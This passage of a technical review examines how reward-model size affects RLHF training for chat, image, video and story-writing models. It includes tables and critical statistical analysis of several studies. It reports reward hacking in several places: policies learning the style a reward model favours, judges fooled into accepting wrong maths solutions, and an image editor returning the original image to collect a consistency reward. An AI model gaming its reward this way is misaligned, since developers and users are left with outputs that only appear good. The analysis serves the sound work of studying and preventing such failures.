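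The benefit in mathematics is harder to interpret. AIME, the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, has only 30 problems, so researchers average many attempts at each one. Chen and colleagues estimate a standard error of about 0.7 points for 64 attempts at each of the 2024 problems. The difference between two policies would then have a standard error of about one point, so random variation in the answers is unlikely to explain a 3-point gap. But *Nemotron-Cascade* reports no repeated training runs for any size, and notes that RLHF itself adds variance. Another run with the same reward model might have scored a point or two higher or lower.

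Some of the 3% may also come from avoiding damage to the policy. Chen and colleagues report that the policy scored 69.0 on AIME 2024 and 53.6 on AIME 2025 before this stage. In three published runs with the 7-billion-parameter reward model, it finished at 64.6 to 66.0 on AIME 2024 and 51.2 to 53.2 on AIME 2025. The two teams may have tested it under slightly different conditions, but the scores suggest that training with the small reward model made the policy worse at mathematics.

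In Hou and colleagues' experiments, the larger reward model judged mathematics answers directly. If NVIDIA's size comparison excluded mathematics prompts, as the final recipe did, the 72-billion-parameter model can't have helped in that way. It more likely helped by encouraging less wordiness and so disturbing the policy's existing reasoning less. On programming benchmarks, the choice of reward model changed scores by no more than 1%.

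After NVIDIA used the 72-billion model to train an 8-billion-parameter policy, the policy's score on IFEval fell from 70.8 to 50.1. IFEval checks whether a model obeys exact instructions, such as a word limit. The researchers attribute the fall partly to the reward model favouring qualities that conflict with strict limits. Users who set a word limit presumably want the model to keep to it, so in this respect training moved the policy away from what they asked for. A later training stage, in which a program checked whether the policy followed instructions, raised the score above its original 70.8.

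### Stabilising training with the smallest reward model

Training with the 7-billion reward model tended to collapse early. The researchers describe three remedies, none of which requires a larger reward model.

One is the KL penalty that their main recipe leaves out, with a small weight of 0.001.

The usual token-level loss gives every token equal weight in an update, so in a batch with one answer of 4,000 tokens and another of 400, the longer answer has 91% of the weight. Sequence-level loss averages within each answer before averaging across answers, which gives each answer 50%. The researchers found that this restrained the growth in answer length.

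Reward shaping limits the influence of extreme scores. It subtracts the group's mean from each reward, divides by the standard deviation, and applies tanh, which maps any number to a value between −1 and 1. An answer 2.6 standard deviations above the mean gets 0.99, and one half a standard deviation above gets 0.46. Tanh thus reduces the ratio between the two rewards from about five to about two.

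The table shows the best checkpoint from each run with the 7-billion reward model, before training collapsed.

| Techniques | Step | ArenaHard | ArenaHard, style control | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL penalty, token-level loss | 350 | 46.6 | 43.1 | 52.6 |
| KL penalty, sequence-level loss | 550 | 48.7 | 46.6 | 53.2 |
| KL penalty, sequence-level loss, reward shaping | 950 | 50.8 | 45.8 | 51.2 |

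The techniques extended stable training from 350 to 950 steps. The 350-step run already included the KL penalty, so the extra steps came from the other two, sequence-level loss and reward shaping. Sequence-level loss improved chat, raising the style-controlled ArenaHard score by 3.6 points. Reward shaping then allowed 400 more steps and raised the ordinary ArenaHard score by another 2.1 points, but the style-controlled score fell by 0.8. With 500 requests, a fall that small could easily be chance. The longer run gave the policy more time to learn the style that the reward model scores highly, but there is no sign that it improved the substance of the answers, and AIME 2025 accuracy dropped by 2 points.

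The three techniques were unnecessary with the 72-billion-parameter reward model. The 8-billion-parameter policy scored 91.0 on ArenaHard and 75.0 on AIME 2025 without them, compared with 90.0 and 73.8 with all three.

These scores are not comparable with those in the table, because the 8-billion-parameter policy was much stronger to begin with, scoring 70.0 on ArenaHard before RLHF. The gaps between its ordinary and style-controlled scores are also misleading, because the same advantage in style moves a score less when the score is already near 100. Without the techniques, the gap was 1.7 points, compared with 5.0 points in the 950-step run, but in log-odds the two gaps are almost identical, at 0.19 and 0.20. The evidence that the 72-billion-parameter model is harder to exploit therefore rests on the experiment that used one policy for all four sizes.

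### Controlling length directly

Developers can also reward short answers explicitly, but a simple bonus for brevity can interfere with the quality signal. GRPO scores each answer relative to the others in its group, so a bonus for one lowers the relative scores of the rest. A good answer just above the group's average may fall below it, and training will then discourage that answer. Weng, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude*, tested an existing length-control method and found that it reversed the direction of training for 11.7% of answers when rewards were finely graded and 0.3% when they were pass-or-fail.

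Their alternative first compares answers on quality alone, then gives a bonus only to the shorter ones among those above average. They tested it with the 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward model. Ordinary training raised a 4-billion-parameter policy's average score on three benchmarks from 20.5 to 32.0, with outputs averaging 4,207 tokens. With the length bonus, the policy reached 32.3 with outputs averaging 2,845 tokens. A second policy, with 30 billion parameters, kept 98% of its gain with outputs about 32% shorter.

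A developer with a small reward model can therefore remove much of the excess length with little loss in benchmark scores. However, Weng and colleagues did not compare reward model sizes, and a length bonus does not correct a reward model's other faults.

Training with a very large reward model can still require length control. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) used a generative reward model with 235 billion parameters, which reasons about two answers before scoring them, but still added a length adjustment and a bonus for good, concise answers. It also added a KL penalty to protect the policy's other skills. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) gives one reason for controlling length. Responses grew quickly during RLHF, but mostly in the reasoning, which the reward model wasn't given. The paper distinguishes this from reward hacking, since a reward model can't penalise text it isn't given.

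In *Nemotron 3.5 Bolt E4B 4GB* (2026), final answers also became considerably longer during training, and the developers again used length penalties. These later projects used different policies, and their reward models were generative rather than scalar, so they don't contradict the result for the 72-billion scalar model. But they suggest that the stable answer lengths seen with that model depended on more than its size.

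### The cost of a larger reward model

A network needs about two arithmetic operations per parameter to process a token, so the 72-billion-parameter model takes about ten times as much compute as the 7-billion-parameter model to score the same answer. It also needs far more memory. The model card for NVIDIA's *Qwen2.5-CascadeRL-RM-72B* (2025) lists 71 billion parameters stored in a 16-bit format, which take up about 142 gigabytes, so the model needs at least two 80-gigabyte processors. The 7-billion-parameter model takes up about 15 gigabytes and fits on one.

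The effect on the whole training run is much smaller if the policy generates long reasoning, because the reward model processes only the final answer. For example, a 7-billion-parameter policy might generate 4,000 tokens for a 100-token prompt, of which the last 500 are the answer. Updating the policy takes about six operations per parameter for each token. A KL penalty also requires a frozen copy of the original policy to process all 4,000 tokens.

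| Invented example, trillions of operations per output | 7-billion reward model, with KL penalty | 72-billion reward model, without |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the output | 56 | 56 |
| Updating the policy | 168 | 168 |
| Running the frozen copy | 56 | 0 |
| Scoring the prompt and answer | 8 | 86 |
| Total | 288 | 310 |

In this example, the larger reward model adds only 8% to the compute, because dropping the KL penalty offsets most of the compute used for scoring. The difference in running time would probably be even smaller. Chen and colleagues report that generating outputs took around 80% of training time for long reasoning, since a policy generates one token at a time, whereas a reward model can process a whole answer at once. An extra 8% of compute is reasonable for a better chat policy and 3% higher accuracy on AIME 2025, which the stabilising techniques did not provide.

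If the policy answers without reasoning first, however, the reward model reads everything the policy writes, and training with the larger reward model takes about 2.4 times as much total compute as training with the smaller one and a KL penalty. For such a policy, sequence-level loss and a length bonus can limit wordiness while adding almost no compute to a training step.

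## Reward models of 1 to 26 billion parameters for images and video

In September 2025, Wu and colleagues at ByteDance described an experiment with images and video similar to NVIDIA's later comparison for chat. They trained reward models with 1, 2, 4, 8 and 26 billion parameters, fine-tuned several generators against them, and had people rate the outputs. With ByteDance's image generator Seedream 3.0, the smallest reward model raised the score by 0.8 points and the largest by 10.7. Size mattered much less with another generator, and a later study of image generation and editing found no overall gain from a larger reward model.

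### From CLIP to vision-language models

Early reward models for images, such as PickScore and HPSv2, start from CLIP, a network with one encoder for images and another for text. Each encoder turns its input into a vector, a list of numbers, and the score is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. An image that matches its prompt gets a high score, and fine-tuning on human comparisons raises the score further for images that people prefer. Wu and colleagues put ImageReward in the same group, although it builds on BLIP, a related network that combines the image and text features before scoring.

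CLIP's image encoder never receives the prompt, so it compresses the image into one vector without information about which details matter. "A red cup on a blue book" and "a blue cup on a red book" contain the same words and tend to get similar text vectors. *PromptEcho* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2026) describes CLIP scores as too coarse to capture counts, spatial relations, or which attribute belongs to which object.

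A vision-language model takes images and text as a single sequence and predicts the next token, so it can relate each part of the prompt to the matching part of the image. Developers can add a regression head to make it a scalar reward model, as with HPSv3, or keep next-token prediction and use it as a generative reward model.

The choice of reward model can greatly affect the generator trained with it. In *Unified Personalized Reward Model for Vision Generation*, Wang, Zang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the open image generator FLUX.1-dev against several reward models, and a vision-language model graded how well the images followed their prompts. The untuned generator scored 59.4. Training with HPSv2 lowered the score to 57.8 and training with PickScore lowered it to 58.6, while training with an 8-billion-parameter generative reward model raised it to about 74.

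HPSv3 has a vision-language base but also lowered the score, to 58.0, so such a base is not enough by itself. *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* (2026) reports that HPSv3 is substantially worse at understanding images than the model it was tuned from. Preference training can therefore damage the abilities that lead developers to choose a larger network.

### Comparing each image with a reference

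Wu and colleagues built RewardDance, a generative reward model that compares two images and uses its probability of answering "yes" as the reward. The model's instruction is to check whether the objects, written text, style and environment match the prompt.

RewardDance trains InternVL, a family of open vision-language models, on verdicts accompanied by reasons that a stronger model, SEED-VL 1.5, wrote. The reasons come before the verdict in some training examples and after it in others. When RewardDance scores images for a generator, it gives the verdict first, so the reward requires no written reasoning.

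RewardDance compares each new image with a reference. To choose the references, the generator produces up to 16 images for a prompt before fine-tuning, and RewardDance compares every pair (120 pairs for 16 images). The images with the most wins become the references. Strong references keep the comparison informative. If a reference is so poor that RewardDance already gives "yes" a probability of 98%, even a large improvement can add only two percentage points to the reward.

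Fine-tuning then uses ReFL, with RewardDance comparing each predicted image with the reference. PPO and GRPO use only the score, but ReFL also runs the reward model backwards to get the gradient. This roughly doubles the compute for scoring, so a larger reward model adds more compute with ReFL than with PPO or GRPO.

### Results for the five sizes

The in-distribution test used 2,500 pairs held out from RewardDance's training data. The out-of-distribution test used more than 4,000 pairs from public datasets, including those of ImageReward and HPS. The image columns give human ratings out of 100.

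| Reward model | In-distribution accuracy | Out-of-distribution accuracy | Seedream 3.0, fine-tuned | FLUX.1-dev, fine-tuned | Seedream 3.0, search only | Text-to-video | Image-to-video |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 74.1 | 67.0 | 74.1 | – | – |
| 1 billion | 64.70 | 69.10 | 74.9 | 70.7 | 75.1 | +28% | +29% |
| 2 billion | 69.36 | 69.59 | 75.3 | 72.4 | 76.3 | +32% | +34% |
| 4 billion | 65.37 | 71.92 | 79.5 | 72.2 | 78.4 | +41% | +37% |
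| 8 billion | 74.92 | 71.94 | 81.6 | 73.0 | 79.3 | +45% | +41% |
| 26 billion | 78.44 | 80.90 | 84.8 | 73.6 | 80.5 | +49% | +47% |

Increasing the reward model from 1 to 26 billion parameters added 9.9 points to Seedream's score but only 2.9 to FLUX's. The smallest reward model had already produced more than half of FLUX's total improvement. The scores come from 240 prompts, so the small differences between FLUX's results with 2, 4 and 8 billion parameters could easily be chance. Seedream's rise is too large and regular to be explained that way.

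The search column gives results for using a reward model to select images without changing the generator. The system starts several images from different random noise and, at each stage, keeps those the reward model scores highest. It then adds some noise back to these and removes it again to produce new variants. For speed, Wu and colleagues used a lighter version of RewardDance that scores one image at a time without a reference.

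With the two smallest reward models, search did slightly better than fine-tuning, and with the three larger ones it did worse. A larger reward model added 9.9 points in fine-tuning and 5.4 in search, whereas in the text experiments it had helped more in best-of-N than in training. The comparison between search and fine-tuning isn't exact, because the two methods used different versions of the reward model.

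For video, raters compared the output of ByteDance's generator Seedance 1.0 before and after fine-tuning. The score is

(number better − number worse) / total number of comparisons

With the largest reward model, the result for text-to-video was +49%. On the 300 prompts of the video benchmark, raters would produce that figure by judging the fine-tuned generator's video better than the original's on 190 prompts, the same on 67 and worse on 43. Every increase in reward model size improved both kinds of video, but the 1-billion-parameter model already gave more than half of the final advantage. Each percentage compares a fine-tuned generator with the original, so raters who compared the 26-billion and 8-billion runs directly might prefer the 26-billion run's videos by more or less than the four-point difference in the table.

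### What the raters checked

These are human ratings, which few experiments on reward model size include. But the image raters checked only whether the main elements of the prompt appeared correctly. A picture of three cats on a sofa could get full marks even if the cats had waxy fur and the lighting was ugly. The video raters also judged how well the video matched the text.

RewardDance's instruction lists much the same things, so the researchers optimised and measured the same quality. They leave aesthetics and motion for future work. To conclude that people would like the images better overall, a reader has to assume that people mostly want images that follow the prompt.

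Counting the cats in an image is more like checking a fact than judging taste. Larger reward models for text improved most on factual questions and much less at predicting users' votes, so the large gain for Seedream fits that pattern. The gain is good evidence that a larger reward model can teach a generator to follow prompts, but only weak evidence that the larger model has learned finer preferences.

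### Whether out-of-distribution accuracy predicts the result

When the reward model grew from 2 to 4 billion parameters, its in-distribution accuracy fell from 69.36% to 65.37%, but Seedream's score rose by 4.2 points. Wu and colleagues conclude that out-of-distribution accuracy matters more, because it shows whether a reward model can judge unfamiliar images.

The correlations across the five sizes only partly support this. The human rating of fine-tuned Seedream correlates more strongly with out-of-distribution accuracy (0.89) than with in-distribution accuracy (0.82), but for FLUX the correlation is stronger with in-distribution accuracy (0.88, compared with 0.75).

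Almost all of this disagreement comes from two reward models, those with 2 and 4 billion parameters. Ranking the five reward models by out-of-distribution accuracy gives the same order as ranking them by Seedream's score, and ranking them by in-distribution accuracy gives the same order as ranking them by FLUX's score. The two orders differ only in whether the 2- or the 4-billion model comes second from bottom. FLUX's scores with these two reward models were 0.2 points apart, so another set of prompts could easily have reversed their order.

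Five points are far too few to show which of the two accuracy tests a developer should trust. A standard 95% confidence interval for a correlation of 0.89 from five points runs from about 0.03 to 0.99, and the intervals for the other three correlations overlap almost entirely with it. Size also predicts the scores better than either kind of accuracy does. The logarithm of the parameter count correlates at 0.98 with Seedream's score and 0.92 with FLUX's. The data do support the claim that larger reward models led to better prompt-following.

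The individual increases in size also show no consistent link between the reward model's accuracy and the generators' improvement. From 4 to 8 billion parameters, out-of-distribution accuracy rose by only 0.02 points, yet Seedream gained 2.1. From 8 to 26 billion, accuracy rose by almost 9 points, and FLUX gained 0.6.

The five reward models may differ in more than size. Wu and colleagues cite the report on InternVL 2.5, a release in which the 1- and 4-billion-parameter models contain language models from the Qwen family and the other three sizes contain language models from the InternLM family. The reward models of those two Qwen-based sizes have the lowest in-distribution accuracy. The 26-billion model in the release is also the only one of the five with a 6-billion-parameter image encoder; the others use a 300-million-parameter one. If the reward models came from this release, the dip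 at 4 billion may reflect the change of language model, and much of the jump at 26 billion may come from the larger image encoder. A different base model also had a large effect among the Skywork reward models for text.

### Larger generators, reasoning data and better references

Wu and colleagues repeated the experiment with Seedream 3.0 Lite, which has about a fifth of the parameters of the full generator. Replacing the 8-billion-parameter reward model with the 26-billion-parameter one raised the Lite version's score from 65.5 to 67.3 and the full version's from 81.6 to 84.8. The full version gained more despite having less room to improve, closing about 17% of its gap to 100, compared with about 5% for the Lite version.

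RewardDance concludes that larger generators need larger reward models to reach their full potential. This is plausible, since a small generator may be unable to produce the images that a better reward model would score highly. But two generators can't establish a trend, and FLUX, which started below the full Seedream, gained only 0.6 points from the same change. The result doesn't contradict the finding that larger language policies gained less from RLHF, because that finding concerned the total gain from a fixed reward model, while the Seedream comparison measures the extra gain from a larger one.

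Other changes to the 8-billion-parameter reward model brought gains of a similar size. Training it to give reasons for its verdicts raised Seedream's score from 81.6 to 83.6. The 26-billion-parameter reward model reached 84.8, so this training achieved about five-eighths of the gain from more than tripling the parameters. It doesn't slow fine-tuning, because RewardDance still outputs the verdict first when it scores images.

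In a comparison of three reward model versions with 8 billion parameters each, the format of the reward affected FLUX more than Seedream.

| Version of the 8-billion reward model | FLUX.1-dev | Seedream 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Scalar, one image | 70.8 | 80.7 |
| Generative, one image | 71.6 | 81.0 |
| Generative, image and reference | 73.0 | 81.6 |

Adding a reference was worth 1.4 points to FLUX, more than twice the gain from going from 8 to 26 billion parameters.

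The quality of the reference images also affected the score. Seedream scored 82.7 when only two images were available and both served as references. Choosing the best two of 16 raised the score by 0.9 points to 83.6, and choosing the worst two lowered it by 2.1 points to 80.6. Most of the benefit comes from avoiding bad references, which a developer can do with a handful of images per prompt.

### What the variance plots measure

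Wu and colleagues also plotted the reward during fine-tuning and its variance over a moving window of 1,000 training steps. The variance shrank early and almost disappeared with the 1- and 2-billion-parameter reward models, but remained high to the end with the 26-billion-parameter model. They interpret low variance as a sign that the generator has collapsed into a few high-scoring types of image, and high variance as a sign that it is still exploring and resisting reward hacking.

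*UniWorld-V2* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025), an image-editing study, found some support for this reading. It used general-purpose vision-language models to score edits. The variance of the scores collapsed early with the 3- and 7-billion-parameter models but not with the 32-billion-parameter model. The editor trained with the 3-billion-parameter model also produced images that departed from the original photograph, visible evidence of reward hacking.

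But variance can differ for reasons unrelated to hacking. A probability can't exceed one, so its variance must shrink as its average approaches one. If the average "yes" probability is 0.5, the variance can be as high as 0.25, but at an average of 0.95 it can't exceed 0.0475. Low variance may therefore mean only that the generator has learned to satisfy the reward model, whether by good images or by tricks. Li and colleagues give an example that involves no hacking. When the instruction is to turn a car red, most edits succeed and all receive nearly the same high score. They exclude such groups from training because the remaining differences in score are mostly noise.

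The reward models may also differ in how extreme their scores are for the same judgement. If one gives two images probabilities of 0.45 and 0.55, and another gives them 0.05 and 0.95, both rank the images in the same order, but the variance is 81 times as high for the second. A window of 1,000 steps also mixes many prompts, so a reward model that gives low scores to failures on hard prompts will show high variance even if the generator draws nearly identical images for each prompt.

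To tell these explanations apart, researchers could score the images from every run with one fixed reward model, or measure how much the images for a single prompt differ. The human ratings already show that training with the larger reward models produced a better generator. They don't show the decline that defines reward hacking, because even with the 1-billion-parameter reward model, Seedream finished above its starting score.

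Theory predicts that a wider spread of reward scores speeds up learning, and another experiment examined this with the reward model's size held constant. *EditScore* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trained two 7-billion-parameter reward models for image editing, one on scores from GPT-4.1 and the other on scores from GPT-5. Their accuracy was almost equal, at 63.7% and 63.8%, but the first gave more widely spread scores and trained a slightly better editor, which scored 6.38 out of 10 compared with 6.29. This difference may be chance, because the researchers' 95% interval in another comparison on the same benchmark extended about 0.17 on either side of the estimate.

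### Accuracy levels off in UnifiedReward-Flex

Wang and colleagues varied the size of UnifiedReward-Flex, a generative reward model that adapts its criteria to the prompt. For a picture of a child healing a wounded kirin, a mythical animal, it adds "narrative and interaction" to its usual criteria of prompt match, visual quality and aesthetics. It learned from human preference pairs for images and videos, with reasoning supplied by GPT-5.2. The table shows its accuracy on four benchmarks.

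| Parameters | Images, GenAI-Bench | Images, MMRB2 | Video, GenAI-Bench | Video, MJ-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 70.3 | 64.6 | 77.5 | 65.2 |
| 4 billion | 72.1 | 68.5 | 80.2 | 67.8 |
| 8 billion | 73.4 | 69.2 | 82.5 | 72.0 |
| 32 billion | 74.8 | 69.9 | 82.8 | 71.3 |

Going from 2 to 8 billion parameters raised UnifiedReward-Flex's accuracy by an average of 4.9 points. Going from 8 to 32 billion, also a fourfold increase, raised it by 0.4, and accuracy on MJ-Bench fell slightly. RewardDance's accuracy did not level off, and its out-of-distribution accuracy rose most with the last increase in size. The plateau in UnifiedReward-Flex could come from disagreement among the people who labelled the test pairs or from a limit in the training data. Wang and colleagues used only the 8-billion version to train generators, so the experiment can't show whether the 32-billion version would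 have trained better ones.

Reward models built from image generators instead of vision-language models also improve with size. *DiT-Reward* (2026) reports that, with the same training data, accuracy rose consistently with the size of the generator used to build the reward model. Fine-tuning with this kind of reward model still led to reward hacking and weaker prompt-following late in training.

### One pair of models with opposite results

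Two studies from 2026 used the general-purpose Qwen3-VL models with 8 and 32 billion parameters as rewards for image generation, without first training them on preferences. The larger model was better in one study and no better overall in the other.

The positive result comes from Liu and colleagues. They show the model an image, ask for a description, and measure how probable the original prompt is as the answer:

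reward = average over the prompt's tokens of log P(token | earlier tokens, image)

If the prompt mentions three red apples and the image contains two, the word "three" becomes less probable and the reward falls. Researchers fine-tuned the image generator Z-Image against each size of reward model with the same data and settings. Gemini 3 Flash then compared images from before and after training. The trained generator's wins exceeded its losses by 18.3 percentage points with the 8-billion-parameter reward model and by 26.8 with the 32-billion-parameter one. The larger model also led to better results on three of four public measures, including GenEval, an automatic test of objects, counts, colours and positions, where it scored 0.82 and the smaller one 0.77. The smaller model did slightly better on short prompts in TIIF-Bench.

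The experiment may overstate the effect of size. The 32-billion model wrote the captions used as training prompts, so the 8-billion model had to score images against another model's wording. Liu and colleagues argue that rewards are more accurate when the same model writes the captions and scores the images. The result also depends on automatic judges, which can misjudge the size of an improvement. *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (2026) compared a fine-tuned image generator with best-of-16 sampling. The fine-tuned generator led by 9.3 points on an automatic test and by 5.5 to 6.5 points when people judged the images.

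*Trust Your Critic*, by Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), found no overall gain from larger reward models. They used Qwen3-VL to score images from 1 to 5 and fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium for image generation and Qwen-Image-Edit for editing. They also trained their own 8-billion-parameter reward models, one for each task. The GEdit-Bench and ImgEdit columns show editing results, and the other columns show generation results.

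| Reward model | GenEval | DPG-Bench | TIIF-Bench | UniGenBench, short | UniGenBench, long | GEdit-Bench | ImgEdit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.52 | 84.08 | 70.17 | 60.71 | 64.67 | 7.54 | 4.35 |
| Qwen3-VL, 8 billion | 0.76 | 86.87 | 75.99 | 67.17 | 74.50 | 7.69 | 4.36 |
| Qwen3-VL, 32 billion | 0.70 | 85.94 | 76.43 | 67.79 | 73.56 | 7.65 | 4.28 |
| Specialised, 8 billion | 0.77 | 87.16 | 77.12 | 69.56 | 76.22 | 7.84 | 4.42 |

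Training with the 8-billion-parameter Qwen model gave better results than training with the 32-billion one on five of the seven measures, and the specialised models gave the best results on all seven. The smaller Qwen model's advantage is unsurprising for editing, because the larger one was no more accurate. The larger model's scores differed from human scores by an average of 0.90 points, compared with 0.87 for the smaller one. For generation, the larger model was more accurate, with an average error of 0.54 compared with 0.63, but the generator trained with it still did worse on three of the five measures.

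How researchers extract the reward may explain why the two studies disagree. Liu and colleagues also tried having the 32-billion-parameter model write a score. It often gave every image for a prompt the same score, which leaves GRPO-style training with nothing to learn from. The trained generator lost to the original slightly more often than it won. A larger model may detect more differences between images, but a coarse scale can hide them. The studies also used different generators and training methods, so this explanation needs a direct test.

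Using a probability as the reward doesn't always work either. *Read It Back* (2026) reports that rewarding an untuned model's probability of "yes" improved results only slightly on TIIF-Bench and not at all on GenEval, whereas rewarding the probability of the prompt improved both. In RewardDance, the probability of "yes" became a useful reward after the model was trained on comparisons.

### Size and specialised training in image editing

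In *UniWorld-V2*, a larger reward model improved image editing slightly. The reward was the average of the possible scores from 0 to 5, weighted by the probability the vision-language model assigned to each. Qwen-Image-Edit scored 7.54 on GEdit-Bench before training, 7.66 after training with a 7-billion-parameter reward model, and 7.74 with a 32-billion-parameter one. When Zhao and colleagues tried this method with a 32-billion-parameter model, the score fell to 4.06, so the gain seems to depend heavily on the details of training.

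Luo and colleagues found that specialised training helped much more than size. OmniGen2, the policy they trained, started at 6.28 on GEdit-Bench. Using an untuned 7-billion-parameter model as the reward lowered its score to 6.22, while an untuned 72-billion-parameter model raised it to 6.42. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on about 70,000 editing examples raised it to 6.68. GPT-4.1 scored both those examples and the benchmark, so the trained reward model may have had an advantage from learning to match GPT-4.1's scoring.

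They also trained specialised reward models with 32 and 72 billion parameters and tested whether averaging four scores from one model is a better use of compute than using a larger model. The table shows accuracy on comparisons by human experts and the number of edits that four H100 processors can score per second.

| Specialised reward model | Accuracy, one score | Accuracy, average of four | Edits per second, one score | Edits per second, average of four |
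|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 65.9% | 72.7% | 37.8 | 16.2 |
| 32 billion | 68.0% | 73.3% | 9.5 | 3.8 |
| 72 billion | 70.3% | 76.3% | 3.9 | 1.6 |

Averaging four scores from the 7-billion-parameter model was more accurate than using a single score from the 72-billion-parameter one, and about four times as fast. Luo and colleagues suggest this is because each pass produces reasoning from a different perspective. Averaging probably also helps by breaking ties, since a pair counts as correct only if the preferred edit has the higher score, and averages are less likely to be equal than single scores.

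A larger reward model can't correct a badly designed reward. Zhao and colleagues first rewarded the editor equally for carrying out the instruction and for leaving the rest of the image unchanged. The editor learned to return the original image almost untouched, and its GEdit-Bench score fell from 7.54 to 1.06. On a scale from 0 to 1, an untouched image gets 0 for execution and 1 for consistency, so the equal weighting gives it 0.5. The researchers replaced the sum with

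reward = execution × (0.6 + 0.4 × consistency)

which gives the untouched image zero. With the same 8-billion reward model, the editor then reached 7.84.

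## Reward models of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters for fiction writing

In October 2026, Raychev and colleagues published an experiment on short stories, which have no correct answer and must be judged on taste. They trained generative reward models, or judges, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters and used them to fine-tune story-writing policies. Larger judges generally led to policies that a gold evaluator rated higher, even when the judge was already larger than the policy. Judges that reasoned before choosing were more accurate than judges that answered at once, but they usually led to worse policies. No people rated the stories, and there are reasons to doubt that readers would agree with the gold evaluator.

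### From Reddit votes to a story-writing policy

The original preferences come from r/WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum where users post stories in response to prompts and readers upvote the ones they like. In *LitBench*, Fein, Russo and colleagues (2026) turned these votes into pairs of stories. They kept stories with at least 10 upvotes and dropped pairs with similar totals. They also required the winning story to be the newer one, so that it could not have won just by having more time to collect votes. The longer story still won in 65% of pairs, so they removed pairs until length no longer favoured either side.

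The 32-billion-parameter gold evaluator was trained on these votes and matched 79% of held-out ones. It relabelled about 21,800 pairs of human-written stories, and Raychev and colleagues trained the smaller judges on those labels. All the judges and policies came from the Qwen3 family.

An answer-only judge reads two stories and outputs "A" or "B". It was trained with supervised fine-tuning, which directly raises the probability of the correct letter. A reasoning judge writes an analysis before choosing. It was trained with GRPO, in which the judge writes eight analyses of the same pair and training reinforces those that end in the gold evaluator's choice.

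The policies had 0.6 to 8 billion parameters and were trained with online DPO. The judge compared each pair of a policy's stories twice, with the order swapped the second time. If the judge picked the same position both times, it had chosen a different story each time, so the pair was discarded.

Every ten steps, the policy wrote stories for 1,000 fixed prompts, and the gold evaluator's comparisons gave each snapshot of the policy an Elo rating, as in chess. Elo is the Bradley-Terry model on a different scale:

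P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(rating of A − rating of B) / 400))

Ratings are comparable only within one set of comparisons. The main results use the average of each run's five highest snapshot ratings, which depends less on one lucky snapshot than the single highest rating does.

### The effect of a larger judge

The table shows the ratings of 4-billion-parameter policies trained with the three largest judge sizes. The figure for the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge is calculated from the reported gap between the two formats.

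| Judge size | Answer-only judge | Reasoning judge |
|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 1467 | 1326 |
| 8 billion | 1513 | 1488 |
| 14 billion | 1630 | 1437 |

With answer-only judges, the policy's rating rose with each increase in judge size, including the two increases beyond the policy's own size. The policy trained with the 14-billion-parameter judge was rated 163 points above the one trained with the 4-billion-parameter judge, which means the gold evaluator would prefer its story about 72% of the time. Among reasoning judges, the 8-billion one produced a higher-rated policy than the 14-billion one.

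The answer-only policies may not have reached their limit. All three peaked between steps 420 and 460 of a run of about 460 steps, so longer training might have changed the gaps between them. In separate runs with an answer-only judge, Raychev and colleagues lowered β, the coefficient that ties the policy to its starting point, from 0.1 to 0.002. The peak gold rating rose from under 400 to more than 1,100, although not with every reduction. The main runs used 0.02, which suggests that they kept the policies fairly close to their starting point.

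To summarise the effect of size, the researchers fitted a formula in which the rating rises by a fixed amount each time the judge or the policy doubles in size. For answer-only judges, a doubling of the judge adds 136 points:

1 / (1 + 10^(−136/400)) ≈ 0.69

The policy trained with the larger judge would win about 69% of comparisons. Doubling the policy's size adds 176 points, which corresponds to a win rate of 73%. With reasoning judges, doubling the judge's size adds 116 points and doubling the policy's adds 119.

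The formula accounts for 95% of the variation in ratings, but it fits six coefficients to only 16 configurations. Each judge format has its own baseline and slopes, so the formula is effectively two separate fits, each with three coefficients and eight runs. The researchers varied the judge's size with the policy fixed at 4 billion parameters, and the policy's size with the judge fixed at 4 billion. They never paired a large judge with a large policy, or a small judge with a small policy, so the data cannot show whether the gains from scaling each one add up as the formula assumes.

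The gains from individual steps are also less regular than the formula predicts. Going from 4 to 8 billion parameters added 46 points, about a third of the 136 the formula predicts per doubling and less than its typical error of 51. Going from 8 to 14 billion, which is less than a doubling, added 117. Each configuration had only one training run, and a second might have given a noticeably different rating. The evidence supports a benefit from larger answer-only judges in this range, but the formula can't be relied on to predict the results of further runs.

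Whether the policy or the judge should be larger depended on the judge's format. With answer-only judges, an 8-billion-parameter policy and a 4-billion-parameter judge reached 1645, compared with 1513 when the sizes were reversed. With reasoning judges, the larger policy and smaller judge reached 1402, compared with 1488 for the reverse.

*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) also examined judges larger than the policy, using school mathematics. It trained small policies against off-the-shelf judges that were given a solution but no reference answer. As training went on, the judges accepted more and more wrong solutions. For a 0.5-billion-parameter policy, the increase was 98% of the maximum possible with a 1.5-billion-parameter judge, 82% with a 3-billion-parameter judge and 37% with a 7-billion-parameter judge from the same family.

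Wang's results suggest that a judge's own ability matters more than its lead over the policy. A 3-billion-parameter judge was six times the size of its 0.5-billion policy, but it was fooled 2.6 times sooner than a 7-billion judge that was about five times the size of its 1.5-billion policy. With only 12 combinations of judge and policy, the study could not formally separate the two explanations. Size did not guarantee a good result either, since a 7-billion judge from another family reached 85%. The larger judges did less harm, but no judge detectably improved the policies' accuracy on new mathematics problems.

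### More accurate judges, worse policies

On held-out pairs of human-written stories, reasoning judges agreed with the gold evaluator more often than answer-only judges at every size, so selecting by preference accuracy would have favored them. The next table compares the policies trained with each type of judge. A positive gap means the answer-only judge produced the better policy, and the last column converts the gap into a win rate.

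| Policy | Judge | Gap in Elo, best five snapshots | 95% interval | Win rate of the answer-only policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 4 billion | −19 | −59 to 25 | 47% |
| 1.7 billion | 4 billion | +94 | 48 to 134 | 63% |
| 4 billion | 0.6 billion | +24 | −2 to 65 | 53% |
| 4 billion | 1.7 billion | +159 | 133 to 214 | 71% |
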